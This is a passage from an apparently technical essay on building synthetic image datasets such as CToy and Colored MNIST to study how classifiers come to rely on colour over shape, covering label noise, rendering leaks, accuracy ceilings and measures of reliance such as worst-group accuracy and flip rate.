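In CToy, a classifier never gets a picture right by following colour when colour and shape disagree. If a network follows colour anyway, the reason must be how it learns. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest an explanation in the dialogue between two students that closes their paper. When a network is large enough to fit the training data in many ways, training tends to produce the simplest fit, and spurious features are often simpler to detect than the thing of interest. Colour is probably such a feature in CToy, since a patch of uniform colour is easier to recognise than an outline.

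In Colored MNIST, when colour and shape point to different labels, colour is right nearly two thirds of the time, so a model's reliance on colour needs no special explanation. Training on more images of the same kind would only reinforce that reliance. In CToy, more images also means more exceptions to the link between colour and label, from which a model can learn that shape is the better predictor.

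A training method can therefore succeed in one regime and fail in the other. For example, a method that makes outlines as easy for the network to recognise as colours may be enough on CToy, because a network that recognises both well will learn that shape always predicts the label correctly. On Colored MNIST the same network will still do best by following colour.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) has the opposite limitation, because it needs several environments to compare. Colored MNIST has two environments with different colour probabilities, but CToy has only one. With one environment, the ordinary solution already satisfies IRM's constraint, so the constraint does not favour shape over colour. Testing IRM on CToy therefore requires a second set of images with a different confounding strength.

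Some methods could work in both regimes but would need different settings. For example, a developer could train a classifier that follows colour, then train a second one that gives weight $w$ to each picture the first one misclassified. In CToy these pictures are the 2,000 exceptions, and all of them support shape, so in principle any $w$ above 1 is harmless. In Colored MNIST there are 9,000 such pictures, and 2,250 of them have labels that contradict both digit and colour. The second classifier should follow the digit when digit and colour conflict once $w$ exceeds 12,750/6,750, or about 1.9. But once $w$ exceeds 38,250/2,250 $= 17$, it should also give the wrong answer whenever digit and colour agree. Tuning $w$ on CToy would not reveal this upper limit.

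### Choosing the numbers

The choice of label noise depends on the question. To find out why networks learn colour when shape would serve them better, one needs labels without errors, or at least without errors that colour helps to predict. To find out whether a method can resist training data that reward colour, one needs noise. In the simplest case, with one coloured patch chosen according to the final label and with errors spread evenly over the other classes, the rule is short. If the label noise is $\eta$ and colour matches the label with probability $q$, the Bayes-optimal classifier follows colour in conflicts when

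$$q>1-\eta.$$

Below this threshold, an ideal classifier still uses colour to some extent if there is any noise. With 25% noise and colours that match 60% of the time, its prediction always follows the digit, but its confidence should be 82% when the colour agrees and 67% when it does not. An experimenter who measures colour reliance by changes in predicted probabilities would therefore find some even in an ideal classifier, and would need to subtract this amount before concluding that a network relies too much on colour.

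The order of the steps matters as much as the numbers. Colored MNIST flips the labels first and then colours the digits according to the final labels, so colour carries information about the flips, and the best rule follows colour when colour and digit conflict. If a programmer colours the digits according to the preliminary label and flips the labels afterwards, colour carries no information about the flips. With the same 25% and 85%, colour alone then predicts the final label only $0.85\cdot0.75+0.15\cdot0.25=67.5\%$ of the time, and the best rule follows the digit in every conflict.

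Using several blocks per picture makes the outcome more sensitive to label noise. Suppose someone adds 5% label noise to CToy, split equally between the two wrong classes, and draws the blocks from the final label. The shape then favours its own class over each other class by 0.95 to 0.025, or 38 to 1. If another class leads by two blocks, the colours favour it by 64 to 1, which outweighs the shape. A little label noise, added for realism, can therefore make colour the right choice in many of the pictures where colour and shape conflict.

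How much label noise is realistic is debatable. One student in the dialogue by Arjovsky and colleagues argues that image annotation often involves several people precisely to make labels nearly deterministic. By that argument, the usual image dataset is closer to CToy than to Colored MNIST in its label noise. Labels can be less certain when they come from outside the image, as in the dialogue's example of X-rays labelled with biopsy results, where even a perfect reading of the image may not determine the label.

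Shapes that are hard to recognise affect a network much like label noise does. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) describes a version of Colored MNIST in which the digit determines the label. When the test pictures were coloured like the training pictures, removing the influence of colour lowered accuracy, although a network that recognised every digit would have lost nothing. Probably the network misread some digits and used colour to compensate, or the correction also removed some information about shape.

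Two control networks are therefore worth training, one on greyscale digits alone and one on colour alone, as *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* does for Colored MNIST. They measure how well an actual network can predict the label from each feature. The greyscale network of Arjovsky and colleagues reached 73.0% accuracy at test, where a network that read every digit correctly would get 75%. This means that it put about 4% of the digits in the wrong half of the range, so for that network the digit predicts the label slightly less well than the specification implies.

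*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* also includes variants in which colour is the invariant feature and the digit is not. These illustrate that a method which compares environments has no information about which feature the designer intended to be spurious. It can identify colour as the feature to discard only if colour's reliability varies between the training environments and the digit's does not. If colour matched the label 85% of the time in both environments, it would appear as stable as the digit and more accurate.

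The last number to set is the count of exceptions, the pictures whose colour does not match their shape. In CToy with one block, where colour matches shape in 80% of pictures, the training set has about 2,000 exceptions, or 333 for each of the six mismatched combinations. Raising the match to 99% leaves 100, or about 17 per combination. A large network could memorise those 100 pictures and use colour to label the rest. It would then make no training errors, so its training accuracy would be the same as if it had learned shape.

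Raising the match makes colour more predictive and also reduces the number of exceptions the network sees, so either change could explain an increase in reliance on colour. A designer can separate the two by enlarging the dataset to keep the number of exceptions constant. At a 99% match, a set of 200,000 pictures contains 2,000 exceptions, the same number as the original set. The larger set also means longer training, which has to be controlled as well.

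### When colour always matches the class

A 100% match between colour and label differs in kind from a 99% match because it leaves no exceptions in the training data. If every triangle is blue, every square green and every circle red, the data contain no green triangles, so the probability that a green triangle should be labelled "triangle" is undefined. A rule based on shape and a rule based on colour both make no errors, and adding pictures does not help because every new one fits both rules. The formula for the effect of an intervention also fails, because it requires label probabilities for combinations that never occur.

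Since the data do not show which property defines the classes, a network that calls a green triangle a square is wrong only under a definition it was never given. A training method that chooses shape here must rely on a built-in preference or extra information, so it cannot be credited with discovering that shape matters. The same preference would make it fail on a dataset where colour defines the class. The data also contain no rare combinations of class and colour, so corrections that give such combinations more weight have no effect, and nobody can compute the worst-group accuracy (the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of class and colour).

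A dataset can still show which feature a network prefers when several predict the label. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of research software, lists one made for this purpose. Each picture is a collage of four blocks, taken from handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs of house numbers (SVHN). The class shown in every block predicts the label in training, but only one block predicts it in each of the four test sets. An ordinarily trained network relies on the handwritten digit, which is the easiest to classify. On the three test sets where another block predicts the label, its accuracy is no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The network strongly prefers the digit, but unlike a network that follows colour on CToy, it has not overlooked any evidence against the feature it uses.

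Dividing the data into environments does not help if colour predicts the label perfectly in every one. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tests IRM on coloured digits with two labels and two colours for each label. In one arrangement, the two colours of each label appeared in the ratio 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. A greyscale classifier "worked perfectly", so the digit's shape was enough to predict the label, but IRM did no better than ordinary training. This is to be expected if the two labels share no colours, as the description suggests, because each colour then points to the same label in both environments and IRM has no basis for discarding colour.

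A few exceptions are enough in principle to settle the question, but random sampling may not produce them for every mismatched combination. With a match of 99.9%, a set of 10,000 pictures contains about ten exceptions, spread over six mismatched combinations. The chance that at least one combination is missing is about 72%. A designer who wants such a strong correlation should therefore fix the number of pictures for each combination in advance.

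## Rendering the images and checking for unintended cues

The probabilities of shape, colour and label determine how well a classifier can do only if nothing else in the images predicts the class. A carelessly written drawing routine can add a cue that predicts the class but isn't in the causal graph. The likelihood of this depends on the kind of renderer.

### From flat shapes to generated photographs

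Drawing flat shapes gives the designer the most control because every pixel can be traced to a line of code, but the pictures have no shadows, depth or clutter. *What Shapes Feature Representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) introduced the Trifeature dataset, which combines ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. *SynCo* (2026) reuses the dataset and describes how the images are drawn. The program rotates shape and texture independently by up to 45° either way, then puts the shape in a 128×128-pixel region at a random place on a 224×224 canvas. If every triangle sat upright in the same place, a network could recognise triangles from a few particular pixels.

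A designer can also select pictures from an existing set that contains every combination of factors. 3D Shapes has 480,000 rendered pictures that vary in floor colour, wall colour, object colour, scale, shape and orientation. Wang and Boddeti (2022) used it to produce data with a chosen causal graph in *Do learned representations respect causal relationships?* They wrote a table of conditional probabilities for each graph and drew floor and wall colours from it by Gibbs sampling, which redraws one variable at a time given the others. For each graph, they then picked 2,000 training pictures and 2,000 test pictures with those colours.

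The images were rendered before anyone chose the probabilities, so the rendering cannot depend on the causal graph. However, the designer can use only the factors already in the set and could not, for example, add a second coloured block. Wang and Boddeti note that their procedure does not explicitly control the strength of the causal relation, so they measured it after sampling. Sampling directly from a table like CToy's does give that control.

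Three-dimensional scenes add light and shadow. Reddy, Godfrey L and Balasubramanian (2021), in *On Causally Disentangled Representations*, built a dataset called CANDLE with Blender, a free 3D graphics program. Each of its 12,546 pictures shows a simple object, such as a cube or a cone, lit by the realistic scene around it. In the causal graph, confounders influence six factors (scene, lamp position, object, size, colour and angle), which produce the picture without influencing each other.

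Some of CANDLE's correlations exist only because of the rendering. Yellow objects were almost impossible to make out against bridges, city squares, stations, playgrounds and a city at dusk, so the dataset has no yellow objects in those scenes. A yellow object therefore rules out five of the sixteen scenes. The CANDLE paper calls this observed confounding, but it comes from leaving combinations out, so it works like selection.

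Reddy and colleagues used CANDLE to test models that compress a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuild it from them. Ideally, each factor has its own numbers. On a scale from 0 (all factors share the same numbers) to 1 (no overlap), nine models scored between 0.11 and 0.27 when the researchers assigned five numbers to each factor. These low scores likely had causes besides confounding. The models rebuilt the scenes well but tended to lose the small objects in them, so the realism of the pictures made it harder to isolate the effect of confounding.

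*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists two larger sets of rendered 3D scenes, 3DIdent with 275,000 images and Causal3DIdent with 277,000, each with ten variables. 3DIdentBox is a toolbox for generating more images in this style. CausalVerse's own dataset is more realistic, with about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos of people in rooms, physical processes, robots and traffic, across 24 scenes. For each scene, the researchers define a causal graph, sample its variables and pass them to a renderer such as Blender or Unreal Engine 4, a video-game engine. The paper reports 3 million video frames in its abstract but more than 300 million in its main text. Since the videos last 3 to 32 seconds, they would average at most about 7 frames a second by the lower figure and at least 67 by the higher one.

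Users of CausalVerse can reconfigure the causal settings, but in the physical scenes the laws of motion determine many of the variables. They can choose a ball's mass and starting height, but not where it will be a second later. Scenes with many variables are also harder to check. Some in CausalVerse have around 100 variables, and any of the almost 5,000 pairs might be correlated by accident.

Learned generators, such as the counterfactual generative networks of Sauer and Geiger, replace the hand-written drawing routine with a neural network. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from text, to produce 152,064 realistic images of four dog breeds in six locations. A prompt template with slots for breed, fur, pose, location and time of day replaces the causal model. A second model captions each picture, and the program keeps only those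 whose captions contain required words such as "dog".

The breed is the causal feature in Spawrious and the background is the confounded one. The dataset links them in two ways:

- In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background in 97% of the pictures from one training environment and 87% from the other. The remaining pictures show a background common to all four breeds. With equal numbers from both environments, background alone predicts the breed with $0.92+0.08\cdot\frac14=94\%$ accuracy.
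- In the many-to-many version, two breeds always appear with one pair of backgrounds and the other two breeds with another pair. The pairs swap at test. In the pooled training data, background reveals the pair of breeds with certainty but not the breed, so background alone gives 50%.

Lynch and colleagues tested ordinary training and five methods meant to improve robustness. All reached 98–99% accuracy on pictures with the training correlations. On the hardest many-to-many split, using a ResNet50 (a larger relative of ResNet-18) pretrained on ImageNet, the best method reached 68.93% and ordinary training 58.70%. The split labelled "medium" was no easier, with a best score of 67.82%.

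A network that used the background to choose the pair of breeds would get all of these test pictures wrong, so the network must have learned a good deal about the dogs even from ordinary training. As with triangles that are always blue, no training picture contradicts the link between the pairs of breeds and their backgrounds, so the low scores show that the network tends to rely on backgrounds but not that it fails to learn from counterexamples.

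### How the renderer can break the graph

Changing an object's colour usually changes its brightness as well as its hue. The usual conversion to greyscale weights red by 0.299, green by 0.587 and blue by 0.114, so full-strength red, green and blue become grey levels of 76, 150 and 29 out of 255. A network trained on greyscale versions of pictures like those in CToy could therefore still tell the blocks' colours apart. If the program colours the shape itself, as in Colored MNIST, brightness also affects how clearly the shape's outline stands out against a black background. A green digit may be easier to read than a red one, so recolouring it can change the accuracy of a network that uses only shape.

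Choosing darker reds and greens fixes the greyscale version, since red at 97, green at 50 and blue at 255 all convert to a grey level of 29. However, a network that receives the raw colour channels then gets a much stronger signal from the blue block than from the green one. For a check on the shapes, it is simpler to keep full-strength colours and average the three channels, which gives 85 for each colour.

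The position of a coloured block can also reveal the shape. Suppose a program places the block where it does not cover the shape. A triangle leaves free space beside its tip that a square or circle of the same size would fill, so a block there shows that the shape is a triangle. The program has added an arrow from shape to position in the graph. The same can happen with anything else the program adjusts to the shape, such as the size or number of the blocks.

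With a text-to-image model, nobody can list all the causal links between image features in advance. Stable Diffusion was trained on real pictures, so a prompt for snow may also produce a sledge or a harness, and may do so more often for one breed than another. Lynch and colleagues sometimes found pictures with no dog in them and introduced the caption filter to remove these, but a caption that contains the word "dog" does not confirm the breed.

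The filter may reject unusual combinations more often if they confuse the captioning model. In a CToy-like set with one block, a filter that discards half of the mismatched pictures and none of the others raises the match between colour and class from 80% to 89%. Spawrious avoids this problem by including 3,168 pictures of each combination of breed and background it uses. The surviving pictures can still differ in other ways. For example, if the captioning model overlooks pale dogs in snow, the dogs left in the snow pictures will be darker than those on the beach. A designer should therefore record the rejection rate for each combination and compare fur, pose and size before and after filtering.

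### Checking for leaks, in order

Each check removes some of the cues from both the training and the test pictures and trains a new classifier on what remains. The accuracy should not exceed the ceiling calculated from the designer's probabilities. For a set with CToy's probabilities and equally common classes, the ceilings are:

| What the classifier gets | One block | Three independent blocks |
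|---|---|---|
| Greyscale picture, shape visible | 100% | 100% |
| Coloured blocks alone, cut out of the picture | 80% | 91.2% |
| Whole picture with the shape masked | 80% | 91.2% |
| Shape masked and every block painted the same grey | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The greyscale classifier should reach nearly 100% accuracy. If it does not, the shapes are hard to read, perhaps because they are too small or the blocks cover them. A perfect score does not rule out a brightness leak, because shape alone is enough to reach it. If the classifier makes errors only on pictures whose original colour does not match the class, it is probably inferring the colours from their brightness. The greyscale check is more informative on Colored MNIST, because label errors limit a classifier using shape alone to 75% accuracy on new pictures.

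A classifier trained on the colour patches alone should reach 80% with one block. A lower score usually means training has failed, since the colour of a uniform patch is easy to identify. A higher score means the patches contain a cue besides the intended colour, such as a slightly different shade of blue in each class.

With one block, a classifier that sees only pictures with the object masked out should also reach 80%. Unlike the cut-out patches, these pictures still show the background and the positions of the blocks. If the classifier reaches 80% on the patches but 90% on the masked pictures, either the background or the block positions are leaking the label.

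The mask must have the same size and outline for every class, because a triangular mask would reveal that the object is a triangle. This is especially difficult with 3D scenes. CANDLE supplies a bounding box for each object, but the box's proportions depend on the object, and the shadow may fall outside it. A classifier can then score above the ceiling on masked images because part of the causal feature is still visible, not because the dataset is flawed.

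The fourth check is worth adding because a leak is easier to see without the strong cue. Suppose 30% of triangles have their single block in the telltale space beside the tip, whatever the block's colour, and no square or circle does. A classifier that also uses position can then correctly identify 30% of the triangles with the wrong colour, but its accuracy on masked pictures rises only from 80% to 82%. With 1,000 test pictures, chance alone can move the score by about 2.5 points either way, so nobody would notice the increase. When all the blocks are grey, the same leak raises accuracy from 33.3% to 43.3%, far more than chance would explain.

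All these comparisons need new test pictures, because a network can exceed any accuracy ceiling on its training set by memorising it. A program can draw test pictures with very little effort, and using 10,000 of them reduces the margin of error at 80% accuracy to about 0.8 percentage points.

If a classifier exceeds its ceiling, the designer can often find the reason by comparing simple statistics between classes, such as average brightness, the number of coloured pixels and the positions of the blocks. The designer can then remove the suspected cue, for example by drawing positions from the same distribution for every class, and retrain the classifier. If accuracy falls back to the ceiling, that cue explains the excess.

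Knowing what to compare is harder with realistic pictures. Hermann and colleagues used attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of a picture contributes to a prediction. They applied them to Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The maps highlighted mainly the background for a network trained on small birds and the bird for one trained on large birds. Such maps can suggest that a cue matters, but confirming this requires changing the cue.

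### Why equally reliable cues can have unequal effects

Images that pass every check can still favour one of the intended cues. A cue's size, contrast and ease of learning affect how strongly a network relies on it, even when its correlation with the label stays the same. In Spawrious, for example, background predicts breed equally well in all three many-to-many splits, which differ in which backgrounds go with which breeds. Yet a ResNet50 with ordinary training scored 83.80% on one split and 53.05% on another. Lynch and colleagues chose the splits partly by how well ordinary training did, so the gap does not estimate what randomly chosen splits would give. They offer no theoretical explanation for the gap.

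Hermann and colleagues separated predictivity from availability, or ease of extraction, more carefully. They began without pictures. Each example has two hidden numbers, a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut $z_s$, drawn around $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, with its own $\mu$ for each feature. A feature's predictivity $\rho$ is the probability that its sign gives the right class, and a larger $\mu$ makes it more predictive. In the basic experiments, the network receives 100 numbers,

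$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length one. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut's signal larger without making it any more predictive.

The researchers trained each network on 3,200 examples, then tested it on 900 combinations of the two features, arranged in a 30×30 grid. They scored how closely its answers followed the shortcut rather than the core feature, and subtracted the score of an optimal classifier for the same data. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the one with the larger signal. When the shortcut's signal was large enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. At a signal ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks showed more of this bias, while linear models showed little.

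Their theory implies that in very wide two-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the prediction is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $\alpha\mu$. Predictivities of 0.9 and 0.8 correspond to $\mu\approx1.28$ and $0.84$, so the prediction should become more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's signal is about 1.5 times as large as the other's. The derivation relies on several approximations and does not predict how large the bias will be in an actual image network.

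In the circle-and-square pictures, the researchers varied the circle's area from 400 to 2,000 pixels on a 224×224-pixel canvas. At four times its base size, the circle covered only about 3% of the picture, yet the model favored it even though it was the less reliable cue. A cue can therefore be highly available without filling much of the image.

They found similar effects in Waterbirds. They fixed the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and trained a ResNet-18 at least 500 times for each kind of change to the pictures. Enlarging the bird, removing parts of the background and turning the background grey each improved accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background. In a CToy-like set, a designer could weaken the colour cue by shrinking the blocks or reducing their contrast, without changing the 80% match.

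Adding independently coloured blocks would change the reliability of colour as well as its area. To vary only the area, the program should pick one colour per picture and use it for all the blocks. Any increase in reliance on colour then comes from the larger coloured area, which grows from 0.4% of a CToy picture with one 4×4 block to about 4% with ten.

A feature's difficulty matters even when the features are the same size. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on 32-bit strings with two features, each linked to the label with a set probability. One of the features they used was whether the first two bits of a block differed, which cannot be determined from either bit alone. In some cases, an easier, weakly predictive feature suppressed a harder, more predictive one. The same may happen to outlines in CToy, since recognising one requires combining many pixels.

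Ease of learning is best measured on pictures in which colour and shape are independent. Researchers can train one network to classify colour and another to classify shape, then compare how quickly they learn. Measuring it on the confounded set is less reliable because the result can partly reflect how strongly a shortcut correlates with the true label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses its own measure of availability and finds that a shortcut scores higher when this correlation is stronger. The measure can also miss a second shortcut that the network learns later than the first.

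Images with conflicting cues need similar care. Tests on hybrid pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, led to the well-known claim that networks trained on ImageNet prefer texture to shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that this kind of test forces a choice between two cues, ignores others such as colour, and tends to treat the more salient cue as the one the network relies on. A CToy picture with a faint triangle and bright green blocks would have the same weakness. If the network answers "square", it may have learned to prefer colour, or it may have been unable to detect the triangle.

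## Building the test sets and measuring reliance on colour

To tell whether a model relies on colour or fails to read the shape, an experimenter needs sets of test images that differ only in how colour relates to class. If the training images came from a hand-written program, the experimenter can make each set with a small change to that program.

| Test images | How the program sets the colour | Question |
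|---|---|---|
| Confounded | As in training | How accurate is the classifier if nothing changes? |
| Colour-randomised | Each colour equally often, whatever the shape | How accurate is it when colour carries no information? |
| Reversed | Always a colour that belongs to another class | How accurate is it when colour always misleads? |
| Pairs | The same picture in two different colours | Does colour alone change the prediction? |

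To make a pair, the program redraws the picture in a different colour with the same shape, position and noise. If it takes all its random numbers from one sequence, a change in the colour step can shift the later numbers and move the shape. Giving each variable its own sequence prevents this. As a check, subtracting one picture from the other should give zero everywhere outside the patch.

A program can reverse the colours of three classes in two ways. It can give each class a fixed wrong colour, such as green for triangles, red for squares and blue for circles, in which case colour still identifies the class for anyone who knows the new code. It can also pick at random between each class's two wrong colours. A blue patch then only rules out triangles, which were originally blue, and colour alone gives at most 50% accuracy. The choice matters if someone uses reversed images to tune a method's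 settings.

### A worked example

Take the triangle example, with one patch that has the class's own colour 80% of the time. Suppose a classifier follows colour whenever the shape is small, which is the case in a quarter of the pictures of every class and colour, and reads the shape perfectly in the rest. If colour matches the class in a share $m$ of the test pictures, its accuracy is $0.75+0.25\,m$:

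$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{confounded:}\quad & 0.75+0.25\cdot 0.8=95\%\\
\text{colour-randomised:}\quad & 0.75+0.25\cdot\tfrac13=83.3\%\\
\text{reversed:}\quad & 0.75+0.25\cdot 0=75\%
\end{aligned}
$$

An ordinary test would have given the 95% but not shown that all the errors fall on the fifth of the pictures with the wrong colour, where accuracy is 75%. A classifier that ignored colour and misread one shape in twenty would also score 95% on the ordinary test, and the same on the other two sets.

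Any two of the three scores determine the third, because each is a weighted average of the accuracy on matching pictures (here 100%) and on mismatched ones (75%). If the third score differs from the calculated value by more than chance would explain, the program that made the test sets probably has a bug.

### Three measures of reliance

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of class and colour where the classifier does worst:

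$$\mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{y,k}P(f(X)=y\mid Y=y,K=k).$$

For the classifier above, worst-group accuracy is 75%, but a small test set tends to underestimate it. Among 1,000 confounded test pictures, each of the six mismatched combinations has about 33. The estimate for a single combination can be off by 15 points either way, and the lowest of the six estimates is typically around 65%. With 1,000 pictures per combination, the lowest is typically around 73%.

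The flip rate is how often the prediction changes when only the colour changes. Measuring it requires pairs of images but no labels. For the classifier above, it is 25% if the new colour always differs from the old one. If the program draws the new colour from all three, a third of the pairs contain two identical images, and the flip rate falls to 16.7%. Published flip rates are therefore comparable only if the colours were drawn in the same way.

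The average causal effect of colour on the prediction compares how often the classifier gives a certain answer after somebody sets the colour to one value or another. For blue, green and the answer "triangle", it is

$$P(f(X)=\text{triangle}\mid do(\text{blue}))-P(f(X)=\text{triangle}\mid do(\text{green}))=0.50-0.25=0.25.$$

On the confounded test set, the classifier answers "triangle" for 85% of the blue pictures and 7.5% of the green ones. This gap of 77.5 points does not measure its reliance on colour. Even a perfect shape classifier would show a gap of 70 points, because triangles are much more common in the blue pictures.

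The measures can disagree, as four hypothetical classifiers show:

| Classifier | Confounded | Randomised | Reversed | Worst group | Flip rate | Effect of blue against green on "triangle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows colour when the shape is small | 95% | 83.3% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25 points |
| Ignores colour, misreads 15% of circles | 95% | 95% | 95% | 85% | 0% | 0 |
| Calls every green triangle a square | 96.7% | 88.9% | 83.3% | 0% | 22.2% | 33.3 points |
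| Swaps triangles and squares if the patch is green | 70% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 0% | 44.4% | 0 |

The classifier that fails on green triangles has higher accuracy than the one that fails on small shapes on all three averages, although it gets every green triangle wrong. The classifier that misclassifies circles has low worst-group accuracy for a reason unrelated to colour, as a comparison of circles of different colours shows. In the last row, green patches switch some predictions from triangle to square and others from square to triangle, so the changes cancel in the average effect.

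A flip rate of zero on enough pairs is better evidence that a classifier ignores colour than an average effect of zero. However, the flip rate also includes changes from one wrong answer to another, and it does not show whether relying on colour does any harm. In Colored MNIST, the Bayes-optimal classifier for the training data always follows colour, so its flip rate is 100%.

Worst-group accuracy also averages over everything that varies within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that a competing method's worst-group accuracy on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, fell by about 34.7% when the composition of the smallest group shifted. In the triangle example, worst-group accuracy could similarly fall if the green triangles became smaller.

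### Varying the confounding strength

To measure how a network's reliance on colour depends on the strength of the confounding, an experimenter trains networks on several versions of the data. Colour might match the class in 33% of the pictures in one version, and in 50%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% in the others. The experimenter then tests every network on the same colour-randomised pictures and pairs.

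The test pictures have to stay the same because accuracy on confounded pictures rises with the match even if the network doesn't change. The classifier that follows colour for small shapes would score 90% at a match of 60% and 99.75% at a match of 99%. The ordinary test score could even rise as reliance on colour grows. A network that follows colour in a quarter of the pictures would score 95% at a match of 80%, and if it came to follow colour in all of them, it would score 99% at a match of 99%.

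An ideal classifier provides the baseline for judging the resulting curve. If labels contain no errors, as in CToy, the ideal flip rate is zero at every match below 100%, so any rise comes from the way the network learns. With the 25% label errors of Colored MNIST, the ideal classifier switches from digit to colour once the match exceeds 75%, so a jump there does not indicate a fault. A steep rise close to 100% may only mean that the network saw too few exceptions.

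Many studies report only two points of such a curve, which is too few to locate where accuracy begins to fall. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), for example, reports that ordinary training on Waterbirds has a worst-group accuracy of 64.9% when the background matches the type of bird 95% of the time and 46.4% when it always does.

*DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) is a good model for a fuller design. Its program draws a handwritten digit and controls six factors independently: position, hue, lightness, scale, shape and texture. For each experiment, Eulig and colleagues choose three values per factor. They train a network to predict one factor while a second is linked to it, which gives 30 ordered pairs of factors. Each training set has 43,740 pictures. They weaken a perfect link either by allowing exceptions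 in 5%, 10% or 20% of the training pictures, or by adding one, two or three new combinations of the two factors while keeping others out of training entirely.

The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy at recognising shape. With linked factors, the test pictures show combinations that were rare or absent in training. The last column is for the linked factor that misled the network most.

| Training pictures | Average over linked factors | Most misleading factor |
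|---|---|---|
| No link | 100% | 100% |
| 20% exceptions | 99% | 99% |
| 5% exceptions | 99% | 98% |
| Three added combinations | 76% | 28% |
| Two added combinations | 64% | 4% |
| One added combination | 51% | 2% |
| Perfect link | 41% | 0% |

Common networks made good use of rare exceptions but only limited use of added combinations. Exceptions in 5% of the pictures restored shape recognition almost completely. Recognition of texture, the hardest factor, recovered less. ResNet-18 recognised texture 39% of the time with 5% exceptions, compared with 62% with no link.

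Part of this contrast comes from the tests. The exceptions make up five per cent of the training set, or about 2,190 pictures, and together they include every combination in the test. The networks that received added combinations were instead tested on pairings they had never seen, which is harder.

In another experiment, one digit always had the same colour, while the other two each appeared equally often in two other colours. A network could have learned from those two digits that colour does not determine shape, but ResNet-18 barely did. Averaged across the linked factors, its accuracy on the digit with the fixed colour was only 2 points higher than when all three digits were perfectly linked, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

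Eulig and colleagues also show that an average over factors can mislead. When hue was perfectly linked to another factor, ResNet-18 recognised hue 74% of the time on average, but 0% with the most misleading factor.

### Recent designs for more realistic images

With photographs, experimenters cannot simply redraw a patch. Three designs from 2026 try to get comparable information in other ways.

*A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* pairs confounded and unconfounded datasets of handwritten zeros and ones, using a hidden variable $U$ that equals 1 with probability 0.4. In the confounded version, the digit is a 1 with probability 0.7 if $U=0$ and 0.3 if $U=1$. The background is blue if $U$ and the digit differ, and green otherwise. In the unconfounded version, the digit doesn't depend on $U$ but still influences the colour, so 40% of the zeros and 60%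 of the ones are blue.

This is the right reference for the paper's purpose, which is to test image generators that have to produce a chosen digit. A standard generator trained on the confounded version made 61% of its zeros and 79% of its ones blue, close to the confounded frequencies of 61% and 78%. But the two versions would be useless for testing whether a digit classifier relies on colour. In both, zeros are green and ones are blue exactly when $U=0$, so a classifier that used only colour would score 60% on each. Detecting this reliance requires a test set with randomly assigned colours, on which the classifier would score 50%.

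The same paper makes confounded and unconfounded versions of CelebA by choosing which portraits to include. This changes how often attributes occur together but does not produce two versions of the same face. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained generator to alter individual chest X-rays and test classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs. The generator produces 16 versions of each X-ray, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages. The researchers then compute the flip rate, the variance of the predictions and the loss on the worst version, and average the predictions over all 16.

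Averaging a classifier's predictions before calculating the loss can conceal its reliance on colour. Suppose a classifier gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.9 in one version of an image and 0.3 in another. The average prediction is 0.6, which gives a logarithmic loss of 0.51, whereas the average of the two separate losses is 0.65. Ibrahim and colleagues report both quantities.

To check their measures, they made classifiers that depended increasingly on sex or age, partly by removing sick men and healthy women from the training data. Across three repetitions, the average of the separate losses rose in a mean of 8.66 of the nine steps of increasing bias, while the ordinary loss rose in only 6.33. The new measures did not always agree. In one experiment, when the share of removed patients went from 90% to 95%, the flip rate rose from 25.6% to 26.3% but the variance fell slightly.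 All these numbers depend on the generator, which, unlike a hand-written program, may change the lungs along with the patient's sex. If it does, a classifier that uses only the lungs will also change its predictions.

Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, a 2026 conference paper, do without altered versions of each picture. They draw a causal graph of the imaging conditions, such as lighting, exposure and noise, and estimate each condition's effect from ordinary test pictures by adjusting for the others. Their measure is the average causal effect on accuracy,

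$$E[M\mid do(V=\tilde v)]-E[M\mid do(V=v)],$$

where $V$ is the condition and $M$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. On ten simulated sets of conditions, they compared the estimates with actual interventions and found an average error below one percentage point. Leaving out or adding up to four arrows in the graph changed the error by less than one point on average.

The effect of a distortion depended strongly on which other distortions were present. Mild impulse noise (stray pixels) lowered a ResNet50's accuracy by 29.1 points on its own, but by 7.0 and 12.4 points in two settings that also contained other distortions. A test that changes one condition in otherwise perfect pictures can therefore give a wrong estimate of the effect in ordinary use. So far the evidence comes from simulated conditions, because public photograph collections rarely include the necessary camera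 data.

Patch colour can also change a classifier's predictions without changing its accuracy. The classifier that follows colour for small shapes scores 83.3% whether all patches are blue or all are green, so an audit that compares accuracy between the two colours would find no effect. The auditor would have to vary whether the colour matches the class instead. Accuracy is 25 points lower when it does not match.

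### Common faults in comparisons

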